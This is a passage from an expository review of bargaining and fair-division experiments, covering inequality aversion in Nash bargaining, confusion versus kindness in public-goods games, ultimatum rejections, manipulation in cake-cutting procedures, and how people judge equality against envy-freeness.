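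Many pairs with two opposite unequal contracts played rock-paper-scissors through the chat to decide who would get the better deal, and the loser almost always kept to the result although nothing enforced it. Pairs with only one unequal contract almost never did this. *Rational Bargaining* treats a preference for such lotteries as a departure from rationality, because it holds that a rational decision maker randomises only between equally good options. Nash's solution can select a coin toss between two agreements without selecting either agreement alone. People who see the toss as a fair way to treat two equal claims have a reason to accept it that does not depend on how they rank the agreements.

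### Money is not utility

Nash's axioms apply to utilities, but most of these experiments measured money. If a person cares about equality, their utility depends on more than their own earnings, so they can violate scale invariance in money without violating it in utility.

Nydegger and Owen's chip experiment shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each player's utility is their own earnings in cents minus k times the difference between the two players' earnings. If the players take 30 chips each, A earns 30 cents and B earns 60, so their utilities are 30 − 30k and 60 − 30k. If they earn 40 cents each, both utilities are 40 and their product is 1,600.

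- With k = 0, equal chips give a product of 30 × 60 = 1,800, so Nash's solution favours them over equal money.
- With k = 0.2, equal chips give a product of only 24 × 54 = 1,296.

Comparing all possible divisions shows that Nash's solution is 40 cents each whenever k is at least 1/6. A modest dislike of inequality is therefore enough to reconcile Nash's theory with what all ten pairs did. B's higher rate per chip now affects how unequal the earnings are, so it is no longer just a change of units.

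The same reasoning applies to individual rationality. In treatment 3, disagreement left B with 120 units and a lead of 60 over A. A player with k above 1/3 would prefer an agreement that gives each player 100 units. Someone who signs that agreement as B accepts less money than disagreement would pay, but not necessarily less utility.

The lottery method answers only part of this objection. It rules out attitudes to risk as an explanation if people treat probabilities as expected utility theory assumes. That is in doubt, since Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink reported in 1999 that people depart even further from risk neutrality when paid in binary lottery tickets than when paid in money. The method also assumes that players care only about their own chance of winning. If they also care about the other player's expected winnings, their utility is not proportional to their tickets, and learning the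 other's prize can change which division they prefer.

Roth and Malouf anticipated this reply and warned that if a theorist can work out the bargainers' utilities from the agreement they reached, no agreement could count against the theory. Galeotti and colleagues likewise note that a proper test would require measuring bargainers' preferences and making sure that both sides know them. The defence therefore has to assume a taste for equality that stays fixed from one negotiation to the next.

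The chicken farm treatments offer a rough test of whether a fixed dislike of unequal earnings explains the results. Disagreement left a gap of 60 units between the players in both treatments 3 and 11. To close it, the stronger player had to give up 20 units in treatment 3 but only 15 in treatment 11. A fixed dislike of unequal earnings should therefore have made equality at least as acceptable in treatment 11, but it was much less common there. The $5 player's knowledge also mattered, which suggests that expectations and argument play a role, although a strong dislike of earning less than the other person could produce the same pattern.

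Experimenters are still working on the question. Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, vary both the bargaining problem and what the players know about each other, to test whether people bargain over abstract utilities at all. But their test assumes that bargainers are selfish, so a defender of scale invariance could still attribute a violation to players who are not. *How robust is the equal split* (2025) extends the study of equal division to three-person bargaining.

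The defence of Nash's theory does not remove the difficulty of explaining a settlement. A bargainer who values equal earnings may accept scale invariance as a condition on utilities and still reject an explanation that measures their utility only by their own money. The explanation would have to include how much each person cares about the other's earnings, and none of these experiments measured that separately from the bargaining.

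## Experiments in which people pick dominated actions

An experimenter can find out how much people care about one another's earnings by offering them a dominated action, which costs them money whatever anyone else does. Many people take such actions when they pay into a common fund, answer a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or report what they want from a shared estate.

People who pick a dominated action may want something besides money, such as a fair result. They may have missed that another action always pays at least as well. Or they may be following a habit from daily life, where people deal with each other repeatedly and generosity or stubbornness can bring benefits later. A single choice looks the same in each case, so experimenters have to remove one possible cause at a time.

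### A public-goods game with four players

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone equally. Suppose four players have 20 units each, and every unit in the fund pays 0.4 units to each player. A unit given is then worth 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the giver, who loses 0.6. A player who gives g units earns

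20 − g + 0.4 × (g + the total the others give).

| Total the other three give | Earnings from keeping all 20 | Earnings from giving all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 30 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 | 44 | 32 |

Giving everything costs the player 12 units in every row, and giving less costs proportionally less, so any gift is dominated. But the four players earn 32 units each if they all give everything, compared with 20 each if they all keep everything.

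*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) reports that in earlier ten-round experiments, people usually began by giving about half of their money and ended by giving 15% to 25%. They gave similar amounts when experimenters formed new groups after every round, so they were not just building a reputation.

### Paying people by rank

Players in this game earn the most by contributing nothing, so a confused player can err only by contributing too much, which looks like kindness. Andreoni therefore designed an experiment that removed the reasons to be kind but left people just as able to make mistakes.

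In the experiment, 120 economics students played ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round. Each student had 60 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to a student who kept it, or half a cent to each of the five members if the student gave it to the group. Forty students played each of three versions. In the standard version, students received what their tokens earned. In the second, they also learned how their earnings ranked within the group. In the third, they were paid only for their rank, from 95 cents for the highest earner down to 65 cents for the lowest.

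Giving is still dominated when pay depends on rank, because each token given raises the other members' earnings relative to the giver's. But giving no longer helps the group, since the five payments always add up to the same amount.

| | Standard | Rank information | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens given in round 1 | 56% | 46% | 33% |
| Share of tokens given in round 10 | 27% | 9% | 5% |
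| Choices to give nothing, all rounds | 27.75% | 43.25% | 74.5% |

Students in the standard version gave something in 72.25% of their choices. In the second version, students also learned their rank, and the rate was 15.5 percentage points lower. Learning their rank may have cleared up confusion or turned their attention to winning. In the third version, students were paid by rank, and the rate was another 31.25 points lower. Andreoni attributes this difference to kindness, because only the method of payment changed between the second and third versions. He attributes the remaining 25.5% to confusion. Kindness explains between 43% and 67% of the giving, depending on how one counts the 15.5 points.

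As students gained experience, the share of giving due to confusion fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the tenth. In a questionnaire after the last round, only two students in each version failed to identify the choices that would earn the most. Yet 22 of the 40 students in the standard version had given something in that round, so most of those who gave knew that giving reduced their earnings.

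People paid by rank can still give out of kindness. One student paid this way switched to giving everything away halfway through, to "give others a chance". Andreoni's method counts this as confusion, and would do the same for giving out of a habit of generosity.

### Playing with computers

An experimenter can also replace the other players with computers, which gain nothing from a gift. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) told participants that their three groupmates were computers. The payoffs matched the four-player example, and the computers chose their contributions at random.

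Participants stated in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, a procedure called the strategy method. When people play this way with other people, about half or more give more if the others give more, and many economists had interpreted this conditional cooperation as a concern for fairness. But people behaved in much the same way with computers. Of the 72 participants, 36 (50%) cooperated conditionally with the computers and only 15 (21%) always gave nothing, according to figures from the paper quoted by ZME Science.

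Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the test in Lausanne with 845 participants, who each played once with people and once with computers. Before the computer game, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that their group contained only computers besides themselves.

| | With people | With computers |
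|---|---|---|
| Average contribution out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Gave more when the others gave more | 76% | 69% |
| Always gave nothing | 10% | 17% |

Someone who understands the game and cares about fairness should cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers. Only 7% of participants did this. Another 9% gave nothing to either, and 65% cooperated conditionally with both.

The form may have encouraged giving, since a page of boxes for different contributions can lead people to vary their answers. But when the experimenters pre-filled every box with a zero, 45 of 64 participants still changed the entries to give something to the computers.

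Kindness seems able to explain much less of the giving here than in Andreoni's experiments, but the two sets of experiments measured people at different stages. In the first round of his rank-pay version, 65% of students gave something, compared with 7.5% in the last. The Lausanne participants had no chance to learn from earlier rounds, and they count as givers if any of their 21 answers was above zero. Both sets of results suggest that many people misread the game at first, but only Andreoni's show how much giving remains after practice.

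Researchers also disagree about why giving declines over the rounds. Andreoni suggested that people who had come to understand the game tried to cooperate, then gave up when others did not. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports an experiment in which contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they also saw what others gave. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, drew the same conclusion from 237 public-goods games. If they are right, much of the early giving came from people who were still learning how to earn money.

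### What people fail to understand

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, reject confusion as an explanation for contributions. Their participants had to pass a quiz about the incentives before playing. At most 4% then gave a wrong answer when asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others had given 30 units in total. The researchers conclude that social preferences are crucial to contributions when people play with people, and that social norms may be the main motive for giving to computers.

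But Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked a different question, whether the amount that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. It does not, and a player who does not know this has not recognised that giving is dominated. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024), Strømland, Koppel and colleagues point out that 74% of participants in Wang and colleagues' second study got this question wrong, although they had passed the quiz. Some may have thought that their gift could influence what others gave in the same round. In a much larger experiment, with 2,042 people, about 40% failed a question like the one Wang and colleagues used.

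The two questions test different things, because a player can work out the best reply to a particular total without noticing that the same reply is best for every total. Wang and colleagues' participants could mostly find the best reply to a given total, which is enough to know that a gift costs money in that case. Their data are weaker evidence that people saw the general rule.

In a more direct test, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, explicitly told some decision makers which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. This had no statistically significant effect on how much they gave, which is hard to explain if most people give because they don't know which strategy earns them the most.

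Habit could explain the results on either side of this dispute, because people who have learned to match what others contribute may do so even when the others are machines. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept that this could explain their results, but reply that the same habit could govern gifts to strangers in a laboratory, so those gifts would not be evidence of a considered preference either. Combining the two kinds of test would help separate habit from error. People who still give to a computer when they know that giving always costs them money and benefits no one are probably following a norm or habit, while those who stop once they learn the rule were probably giving by mistake.

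### Why a dominant action can be hard to see

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a way to tell which dominant actions people are likely to miss. An action is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative in every case. Li calls it *obviously* dominant if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative, judged from the point where the choices first differ. A person can then see that it is best without going through each case.

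Keeping everything in the four-player game is dominant but not obviously dominant, because the worst result from keeping everything (20 units, when no one else gives anything) is lower than the best result from giving everything (32 units, when everyone else gives everything too). A player who compares these two results may conclude that giving can earn more. To see the error, the player has to hold the others' contributions fixed and compare the two choices within each row of the table.

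Li applied the idea to procedures in which people report what they want. Such a procedure is strategy-proof if honesty is dominant, and obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is dominant but not obviously so, because a low bid could still win at a very low price. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left, each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. Staying in until the price reaches one's true value is obviously dominant, and Li found that people played the dominant strategy much more often in this auction than in the sealed-bid one.

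But this cannot fully explain why people give to computers. The strategy method already separates the cases, because each question fixes the others' average contribution. In each question, both payoffs are guaranteed and keeping everything earns more than giving, so keeping is obviously dominant. People who gave anyway must have misjudged the payoffs, taken the form as a cue to give, or followed a norm. Describing the dominant action better might help only some of them.

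### Rejected offers in ultimatum games

The responder in an ultimatum game has a much simpler problem. Accepting an offer of $2 out of $10 is obviously dominant in money terms, because rejecting it pays nothing.

In the first ultimatum game experiment, published by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, responders rejected some positive offers. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues, 2018) reports that in later experiments proposers almost never offer less than 20% or more than 50% of the money, and the vast majority offer between 30% and 50%. It adds that responders are likely to reject offers below 25%.

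Confusion is an unlikely explanation for refusing $2 in favour of nothing. A dislike of inequality explains it easily. If utility is again a person's own earnings minus k times the gap between the two players' earnings, an offer of x dollars out of 10, where x is below 5, has a utility of

x − k × (10 − 2x),

while rejection has a utility of zero. The responder should reject any offer below 10k/(1 + 2k). With k = 0.5, this is $2.50, or a quarter of the total. For such a person rejection is the best reply to a low offer, although it remains dominated in money. A bargainer who accepts less than the disagreement payoff to equalise earnings gives up money for the same reason.

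Anger at the proposer would also lead people to reject low offers. An experimenter can separate this anger from a dislike of unequal results by letting a random device choose the split. A responder who dislikes inequality should still refuse $2, but one who wants to punish greed has no one to punish. Habit is harder to rule out. People who refuse bad deals in daily life may get better offers later. If responders are applying this lesson to strangers they will never meet again, they should reject fewer offers as they get used to one-off dealings.

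A related game provides some evidence that preferences, rather than miscalculation, explain such choices. Players who rejected an offer could make a counteroffer, but the sum to divide had shrunk. According to Andreoni, Ochs and Roth found in 1989 that people often asked for less money than they had just refused. Bolton found in 1991 that such counteroffers became much rarer when he paid people by rank. If miscalculation had caused most of them, changing the method of payment should have made less difference.

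Generous offers are weaker evidence of a taste for fairness than rejections are. In an online experiment by Capraro and colleagues, proposers divided 40 cents in an ultimatum game and also played a dictator game in which they could share 30 cents with someone who already had 10. About a fifth offered half in the ultimatum game but kept everything in the dictator game. A selfish proposer who feared rejection would do the same, although Capraro and colleagues call this behaviour inconsistent.

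### Misreports that can pay

Procedures for dividing goods depend on what people report about their own tastes. Many guarantee a fair result to those who report honestly, but honesty is often not a dominant strategy. When it isn't, a lie can leave a person better or worse off than honesty would, depending on what the other person reports.

Adjusted winner is a procedure Brams and Taylor designed for dividing goods between two people. Each person distributes 100 points among the goods according to how much they value them. Each good initially goes to the person who gave it more points. The person who is ahead in points then hands over goods, or fractions of goods, until both people's shares are worth the same number of points by their own reports.

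Suppose Ann values a house at 70 points and a boat at 30, while Bob values each at 50.

| Ann reports (house, boat) | Ann receives | Worth to Ann | Worth of Bob's share to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 (honest) | 5/6 of the house | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| 51, 49 | 99% of the house | 69.3 | 30.7 |
| 49, 51 | 99% of the boat | 29.7 | 70.3 |

Ann gains 11 points over honesty by reporting 51 points for the house. If she mistakenly thinks Bob values the house at 48 and so reports 49, she loses the house and envies Bob. Bob reports honestly and gets at least half of the total by his own valuation every time. The procedure guarantees each person a fair share only if that person is honest, so neither is guaranteed one if both misreport.

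*Fair, Efficient and Envy-Free Bargaining* (Daniel and Parco, 2005) tested the adjusted winner procedure with human participants. According to a review in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018), participants still manipulated their reports, but the outcomes were much more efficient than in simple auction-like bargaining, where people often missed deals that would have benefited both sides.

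Schneider and Krämer (2004), in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, compared two versions of Knaster's procedure with divide-and-choose, in which one person divides the goods and the other picks a share. In Knaster's procedure, people state what each good is worth to them, the highest bidder receives it, and money compensates the others. Participants largely preferred the version called adjusted Knaster. Kyropoulou and colleagues report that both versions produced fairer and more efficient results than divide-and-choose when everyone followed the rules honestly, but about equally good results when participants could deviate. Hosseini and colleagues cite both of these experiments, along with the cake-cutting study, as cases in which strategic behaviour destroyed guarantees such as envy-freeness.

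The lies in such experiments may be reasonable gambles by people who want more for themselves, so they need not reveal anything about fairness. Experimenters can test this by varying what participants know about each other, since a calculated lie should change with the other person's tastes, but a habit of understating or exaggerating should not.

### Cutting cakes in the laboratory

Kyropoulou and colleagues varied this information in an experiment at the University of Essex. They analysed the cuts of 133 participants who divided imaginary cakes on a screen. Each cake was a line worth 120 points in total, and only some stretches of it had value to the participant.

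Participants used each of eight procedures seven times, and the other players' tastes stayed the same throughout. In the last two rounds, participants could see those tastes. The other players were computer programs that always cut and chose honestly, but participants did not know this. The instructions suggested the honest cut and explained that a different cut might earn more or less.

In ordinary cut-and-choose, the participant cut the cake and the program took the piece worth more under its valuation. In the symmetric version, each marked the point that halved the cake under their own valuation, and the cake was cut midway between the marks. Last diminisher and Dubins–Spanier give a piece from the left end to whoever will accept the smallest one, then repeat with the people who remain. Even–Paz repeatedly splits the cake and the group in half until each person has a piece.

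Selfridge–Conway is the most complicated procedure in the experiment and works as follows.

1. The first person cuts the cake into three pieces that they value equally.
2. The second trims the piece they like best until it is worth the same to them as their second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. The third chooses a piece. The second chooses next but must take the trimmed piece if it is still there, and the first gets the last piece.
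4. Whichever of the second and third does not have the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three. The person with the trimmed piece chooses first, then the first person, then the cutter.

| Procedure | People | Envy-free if all are honest | Rounds in which the participant felt envy | Average points, tastes hidden | Average points, tastes shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | Yes | 7% | 77 | 87 |
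| Symmetric cut-and-choose | 2 | Yes | 18% | 84 | 88 |
| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | Yes | 29% | 44 | 49 |
| Last diminisher | 3 | No | 49% | 40 | 46 |
| Dubins–Spanier | 3 | No | 64% | 48 | 45 |
| Last diminisher | 4 | No | 55% | 41 | 43 |
| Dubins–Spanier | 4 | No | 77% | 23 | 25 |
| Even–Paz | 4 | No | 93% | 27 | 28 |

In this table, a difference of even one point counts as envy. Because the programs were honest, all the envy in the first three procedures came from the participants' departures from honesty. The other procedures guarantee proportional shares but can produce envy even if everyone is honest. With four people, an honest cutter gets at least 30 points, but participants averaged less than this in Dubins–Spanier and Even–Paz.

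A player who lies can end up envious and still get more than they would have by being honest. Kyropoulou and colleagues construct a cake for which the first cutter in Selfridge–Conway can get almost 4/9 of the value by cutting dishonestly, compared with 1/3 by cutting honestly. The cutter then values another player's share at 5/9 and so envies that player, but a person who cares only about their own share should accept this.

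Participants did learn to exploit some procedures. An honest cutter earned 60 points in ordinary cut-and-choose, while participants averaged 68 in the first round and 89 in the last. Honest cutting earned 90 points in the next procedure, symmetric cut-and-choose, but participants averaged only 81 in its first round. Kyropoulou and colleagues found that participants were repeating a trick that had worked earlier in the experiment, cutting slightly to the right of the honest point, which lost them money as soon as the rules changed.

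### Misreports that can never pay

Some cuts were dominated by repeating an earlier cut. Suppose a cake runs from 0 to 100. Alice cuts at 40, and Bob takes the right-hand piece, which leaves her with everything from 0 to 40. If Bob always takes the piece he values more, the point that divides the cake into two pieces he values equally must lie to the right of 40. Alice might now get more by cutting at 50. But if she cuts at 30, Bob will take the right-hand piece again and she will get only the part from 0 to 30, so cutting at 30 is dominated by cutting at 40 again.

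From the second round on, 39% of cuts in ordinary cut-and-choose and 44% in the symmetric version were dominated in this way. Only 32 of the 133 participants avoided such cuts in the ordinary version, and only 23 did in the symmetric one. Kyropoulou and colleagues were surprised that so many people behaved in a way that was "so clearly irrational".

Li's idea does not explain these choices if Alice knows how Bob decides, since by cutting at 30 she can get at most what she is sure to get at 40. But the participants did not know that they faced a program with a fixed rule. Someone who thought the other player might be unpredictable or bluffing could not be certain that a cut further left would fail. Someone who thought the other player was human might also have wanted to give them a larger piece. An experimenter could test these possibilities by telling participants exactly how the program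 chooses.

People also misreport when honesty is dominant from the start. Brams and Kilgour devised procedures that make honesty dominant for a buyer and a seller who submit sealed bids. One way to do this is to have the buyer pay the seller's asking price and the seller receive the buyer's bid, while an outsider covers the difference. A buyer who values the item at $100 then gains nothing by bidding $80. If the seller asks $70, the buyer pays $70 with either bid. If the seller asks $90, the low bid loses a deal that would have been worth $10 to the buyer.

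*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people persistently shade their bids even though honest bidding is the dominant strategy. Honest bidding is not obviously dominant here, because an honest bid may earn nothing while a low bid may earn a lot if the seller asks for little. Shading is also a sensible habit in ordinary haggling, where a lower bid often lowers the price. An experimenter could separate this habit from a failure to understand the procedure by asking buyers beforehand whether a lower bid would change the price they pay, then checking whether those who answer correctly still shade.

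## Studies of how people judge the division of goods

When two people divide money unequally, the one who gets less would prefer the other's share, so inequality and envy always occur together. When they divide goods, inequality can occur without envy. A brother who inherits the piano and a sister who inherits the car may each prefer their own bundle, even if one of them is much better off than the other. Such a division is envy-free, because neither would rather have the other's bundle, but it is not equal. Researchers have used such problems to test whether people care more about equality or envy-freeness. People usually favor equality, but the result depends on why people value the goods and how the researcher words the question.

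### Needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, the men differed in their needs. Jones's body got 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's got 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both men cared only about the vitamin.

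Other applicants read that the men had different tastes. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In a third version, the men disagreed about how much vitamin the fruits contained, and nobody knew who was right. All the versions used the same numbers, and each applicant saw only one.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Value to Jones, Smith | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
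|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

A rule that uses only these values must give the same division in all three versions. Nash's solution, for example, gives Jones all the grapefruit if both men get nothing when they disagree. Only 2% of respondents chose that division when the question concerned needs, but it was the most popular choice when the question concerned tastes. Envy-freeness and proportionality cannot explain the choices either, because all five divisions satisfy both.

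Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20 and kept everything else the same. This only changes the units of Smith's utility, so under scale invariance the division of fruit should not change. In the needs version, 82% of respondents now gave Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith the other 8 and all the avocados, so each man gets 400 milligrams. Jones would get twice as much vitamin from Smith's grapefruit as from his own, so he envies Smith, and he receives only a third of the total by his own valuation. The other four divisions on the list were envy-free and proportional, but only 18% chose one of them.

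In the tastes version, only 6% chose to equalise the values, and the share who gave Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35% to 47%. Respondents would compensate Smith for a poor metabolism but not for a weak appetite.

Respondents were willing to compensate Smith only up to a point. When his body could extract only 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, giving both men equal amounts of it left Jones with only 2 grapefruit. Only 38% of respondents chose that division, and 27% let Jones keep 6. Bargainers in Paris and Tokyo had also chosen equality less often when it required a very large sacrifice.

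The beliefs version instead divided people over whether to respect the men's own beliefs or treat the men as identical. A third of respondents gave both men 6 of each fruit, presumably because a fruit contains the same amount of vitamin whoever eats it. But Jones and Smith would both prefer that Jones get 9 grapefruit and Smith get all the other fruit, since each would then expect to get more vitamin.

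To remove that complication, Yaari and Bar-Hillel described a $1,000 estate that one heir believes is worth $1,200 and the other $800. Neither will learn what the other received. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each heir $500, and 48% gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would believe he had received half.

People can also judge two problems differently when both are about needs and offer the same combinations of benefits. In a further version, Jones needs a vitamin found in grapefruit but must also eat some avocado to absorb it, while Smith needs only a vitamin found in avocados. The achievable pairs of benefits are the same as in the original needs question, but the share of respondents who chose 800 for each fell from 82% to 37%, and the share who chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith rose from 2% to 38%. The second division gives each man 6 avocados, the only fruit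 both need, so many respondents may have been dividing the scarce fruit equally. Under Nash's theory the two problems are identical, because the theory describes a problem only by the utilities that people can reach.

The applicants answered at the end of an entrance examination, so some may have looked for a correct solution instead of consulting their sense of justice. This probably did not affect the results much, since people at lectures gave similar answers, as did two groups of economists and economics graduate students who saw the original question.

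### Equality before freedom from envy

The respondents who left Jones envious had a reason to favour Smith, whose body made poor use of the fruit. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) tested whether people also put equality first when no one has a special need. At the University of Bonn, 204 participants negotiated by computer over goods labelled with letters, which were worth different amounts to different players. Players could send messages and proposals, and got nothing for a round if they did not agree in time. After the session, the experimenters paid them according to the value of the goods they had obtained.

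In one problem, two players had to divide four goods. These were the two main candidates.

| Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Value to players 1 and 2 | Envy | Pairs choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | A and B | 46, 47 | Player 1 values A and B at 60 | 21 |
| A and C | B and D | 55, 38 | None | 1 |

Across three problems with this structure, 62 of the 70 pairs that reached agreement chose the nearly equal division and four chose the envy-free one. Both divisions are efficient and have the same total value, so a preference for efficiency cannot explain the result.

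In three similar problems, the nearly equal division was also envy-free. Of the 70 pairs, 66 chose it, and none chose the alternative, which was unequal and not envy-free. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness matters as a secondary criterion, because four pairs chose the unequal division when it was envy-free and none did when it was not. This evidence is weak. Their test gives a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.12.

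Groups of three could use money to correct either inequality or envy. In one round they had to divide three goods and 8 units of money.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Player 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If player 1 takes A, player 2 takes B and player 3 takes C, the goods are worth 45, 40 and 45 to their owners. Player 2 has the least, but only player 3 feels envy, because player 3 values A at 50. Half of the 16 groups gave 6 units of money to player 2 and 1 to each of the others, so everyone ended with a total of 46. No group used the money to remove player 3's envy.

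People also cared about how a result was reached. In another round, a group could reach payoffs of 45, 45 and 50 in two ways, both envy-free. In the first, the goods alone were worth 40, 45 and 50, and a payment of 5 raised the lowest amount to 45. In the second, the goods gave everyone 45, and the payment raised one player to 50. Eleven groups chose the first way and four chose the second, a difference just short of statistical significance. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that players saw the division as two steps and wanted the money to reduce an inequality rather than create one.

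Across all the problems, about 70% of agreements had the smallest possible gap in payoffs. Among pairs, 85% of agreements were efficient and 51% were envy-free. Among groups of three, 92% were efficient and only 31% were envy-free. The exact percentages depend on the problems, many of which Herreiner and Puppe designed to bring the criteria into conflict.

A defender of envy-freeness can object that the players did not keep the goods. Player 3 might envy the owner of good A during the round, but would leave with cash, which is easy to compare. Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge this problem and suspect that laboratory experiments make comparisons between people easier than they are in daily life. Siblings dividing their parents' furniture, for example, have no common unit for measuring each other's happiness. But when the experimenters hid the values and showed only how each player ranked the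 bundles, pairs still looked for equality and apparently used the ranks to measure it.

Bargainers might also settle on equality to end an argument, but outsiders, who have no argument to end, gave similar answers in a student questionnaire described in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007). *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reports the responses to a three-person problem almost identical to the one above, with 5 units of money. About 55% of respondents equalised the payoffs, and 13% chose the efficient envy-free division. In a pair of problems with the same structure, answers did not differ significantly between outsiders and recipients.

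Envy-freeness did influence some answers. In two other problems, many respondents left a good undistributed because giving it to anyone would have caused envy. Avoiding waste therefore does not always come first, although bargainers had been reluctant to choose equality when it destroyed value.

### Dividing a pirate's treasure

Hosseini (2023), in *The Fairness Fair*, argued that designers should consider human perceptions when deciding which solutions are fair. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues then tested whether people recognise the differences between envy-freeness, proportionality and the weaker conditions theorists use when goods cannot be split.

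Each participant played one of four pirates who had found ten objects. Participants saw how much each object was worth to them, which objects they had received and, in most versions, what the other pirates had received. The researchers drew the values at random from 1 to 50.

| Object | Value | Object | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy | 43 | Jacket | 30 |
| Diamond | 38 | Treasure map | 20 |
| Radio | 32 | Necklace | 7 |
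| Stone bust | 31 | Silver brick | 4 |
| Basketball | 30 | Rum barrel | 1 |

The total is 236, so a proportional share must be worth at least 59. This participant received the trophy and the jacket, worth 73. Two weaker conditions have lower minimum values.

- **Proportionality up to one good** requires that the bundle would reach 59 if the participant could add one object from outside it. Since the trophy is worth 43, a bundle worth 16 could meet this condition.
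- **The maximin share** is the most a participant could guarantee themselves by sorting all the objects into four bundles and then receiving the worst one. Here it is 55. The best sorting puts the trophy with the necklace, brick and rum, the diamond with the map, the radio with the bust, and the basketball with the jacket.

The study also included envy-free divisions, and divisions that were envy-free up to one good but left the participant envying someone. In divisions that represented either of the two weaker versions of proportionality, the participant always got less than a quarter of the total by their own valuation, so that a generous bundle could not count as an example of a weak condition.

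The 150 participants were experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada. Each had to pass a short tutorial and then judged ten divisions for a fixed payment of $1. The researchers assigned 30 people to each of five treatments.

| Treatment | Bundles shown | Others' values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | No | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | All | No | Is your share acceptable? |
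| 3 | All | No | Would you keep your treasure or swap with another pirate? |
| 4 | All | Yes | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | All | Yes | Would you keep your treasure or swap with another pirate? |

When others' values were shown, participants saw how much each of the other pirates valued his or her own bundle and the participant's bundle. The researchers counted both "acceptable" and "keep" as signs that a participant thought the bundle fair. Their test statistics imply the following rates for four of the treatments, each based on 60 answers.

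| Division | 1: Acceptable | 2: Acceptable | 3: Keep | 5: Keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of the total value | 93% | – | – | – |
| Envy-free | – | 90% | 92% | 65% |
| Proportional | 85% | 97% | 45% | 30% |
| Envy-free up to one good | – | 60% | 15% | 17% |
| Proportional up to one good | 78% | 85% | 10% | 15% |
| Maximin share | 77% | 75% | 7% | 13% |
| Just below the maximin share | 13% | – | – | – |

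### How large a share has to be

In treatment 1, participants accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that were proportional only up to one good. The difference was not statistically significant. But with 60 answers per condition, the true gap could be about 20 percentage points in favour of proportional shares or several points the other way, so the result does not establish that people regard the two as equally fair.

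Acceptance dropped sharply at a lower threshold, the maximin share. Participants accepted 77% of bundles that met it but only 13% of those slightly below it. They are unlikely to have sorted ten objects into the best possible four bundles in their heads. The maximin share was the best predictor of acceptance in one of the researchers' statistical models, but in another the best predictor was the fraction of the total value that the participant received. People may simply have a rough idea of the smallest share they would accept, and the maximin share may be close to it in these problems.

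### When the logical order fails

Some of these conditions imply others. If each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the goods in it, every envy-free division is proportional, and every division that is envy-free up to one good is proportional up to one good. Someone who followed these implications would judge the stronger condition in each pair at least as favourably as the weaker one.

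In treatment 2, people did the opposite. They accepted 97% of proportional divisions and 90% of envy-free ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But they accepted 85% of divisions that were proportional up to one good and only 60% of those that were envy-free up to one good, a statistically significant difference. The reason is unclear. Participants envied someone in both cases, since anyone with less than a quarter of the value must prefer at least one of the other three bundles. The difference also disappeared when the researchers asked about swapping, so it may have come from the particular divisions these 30 people saw.

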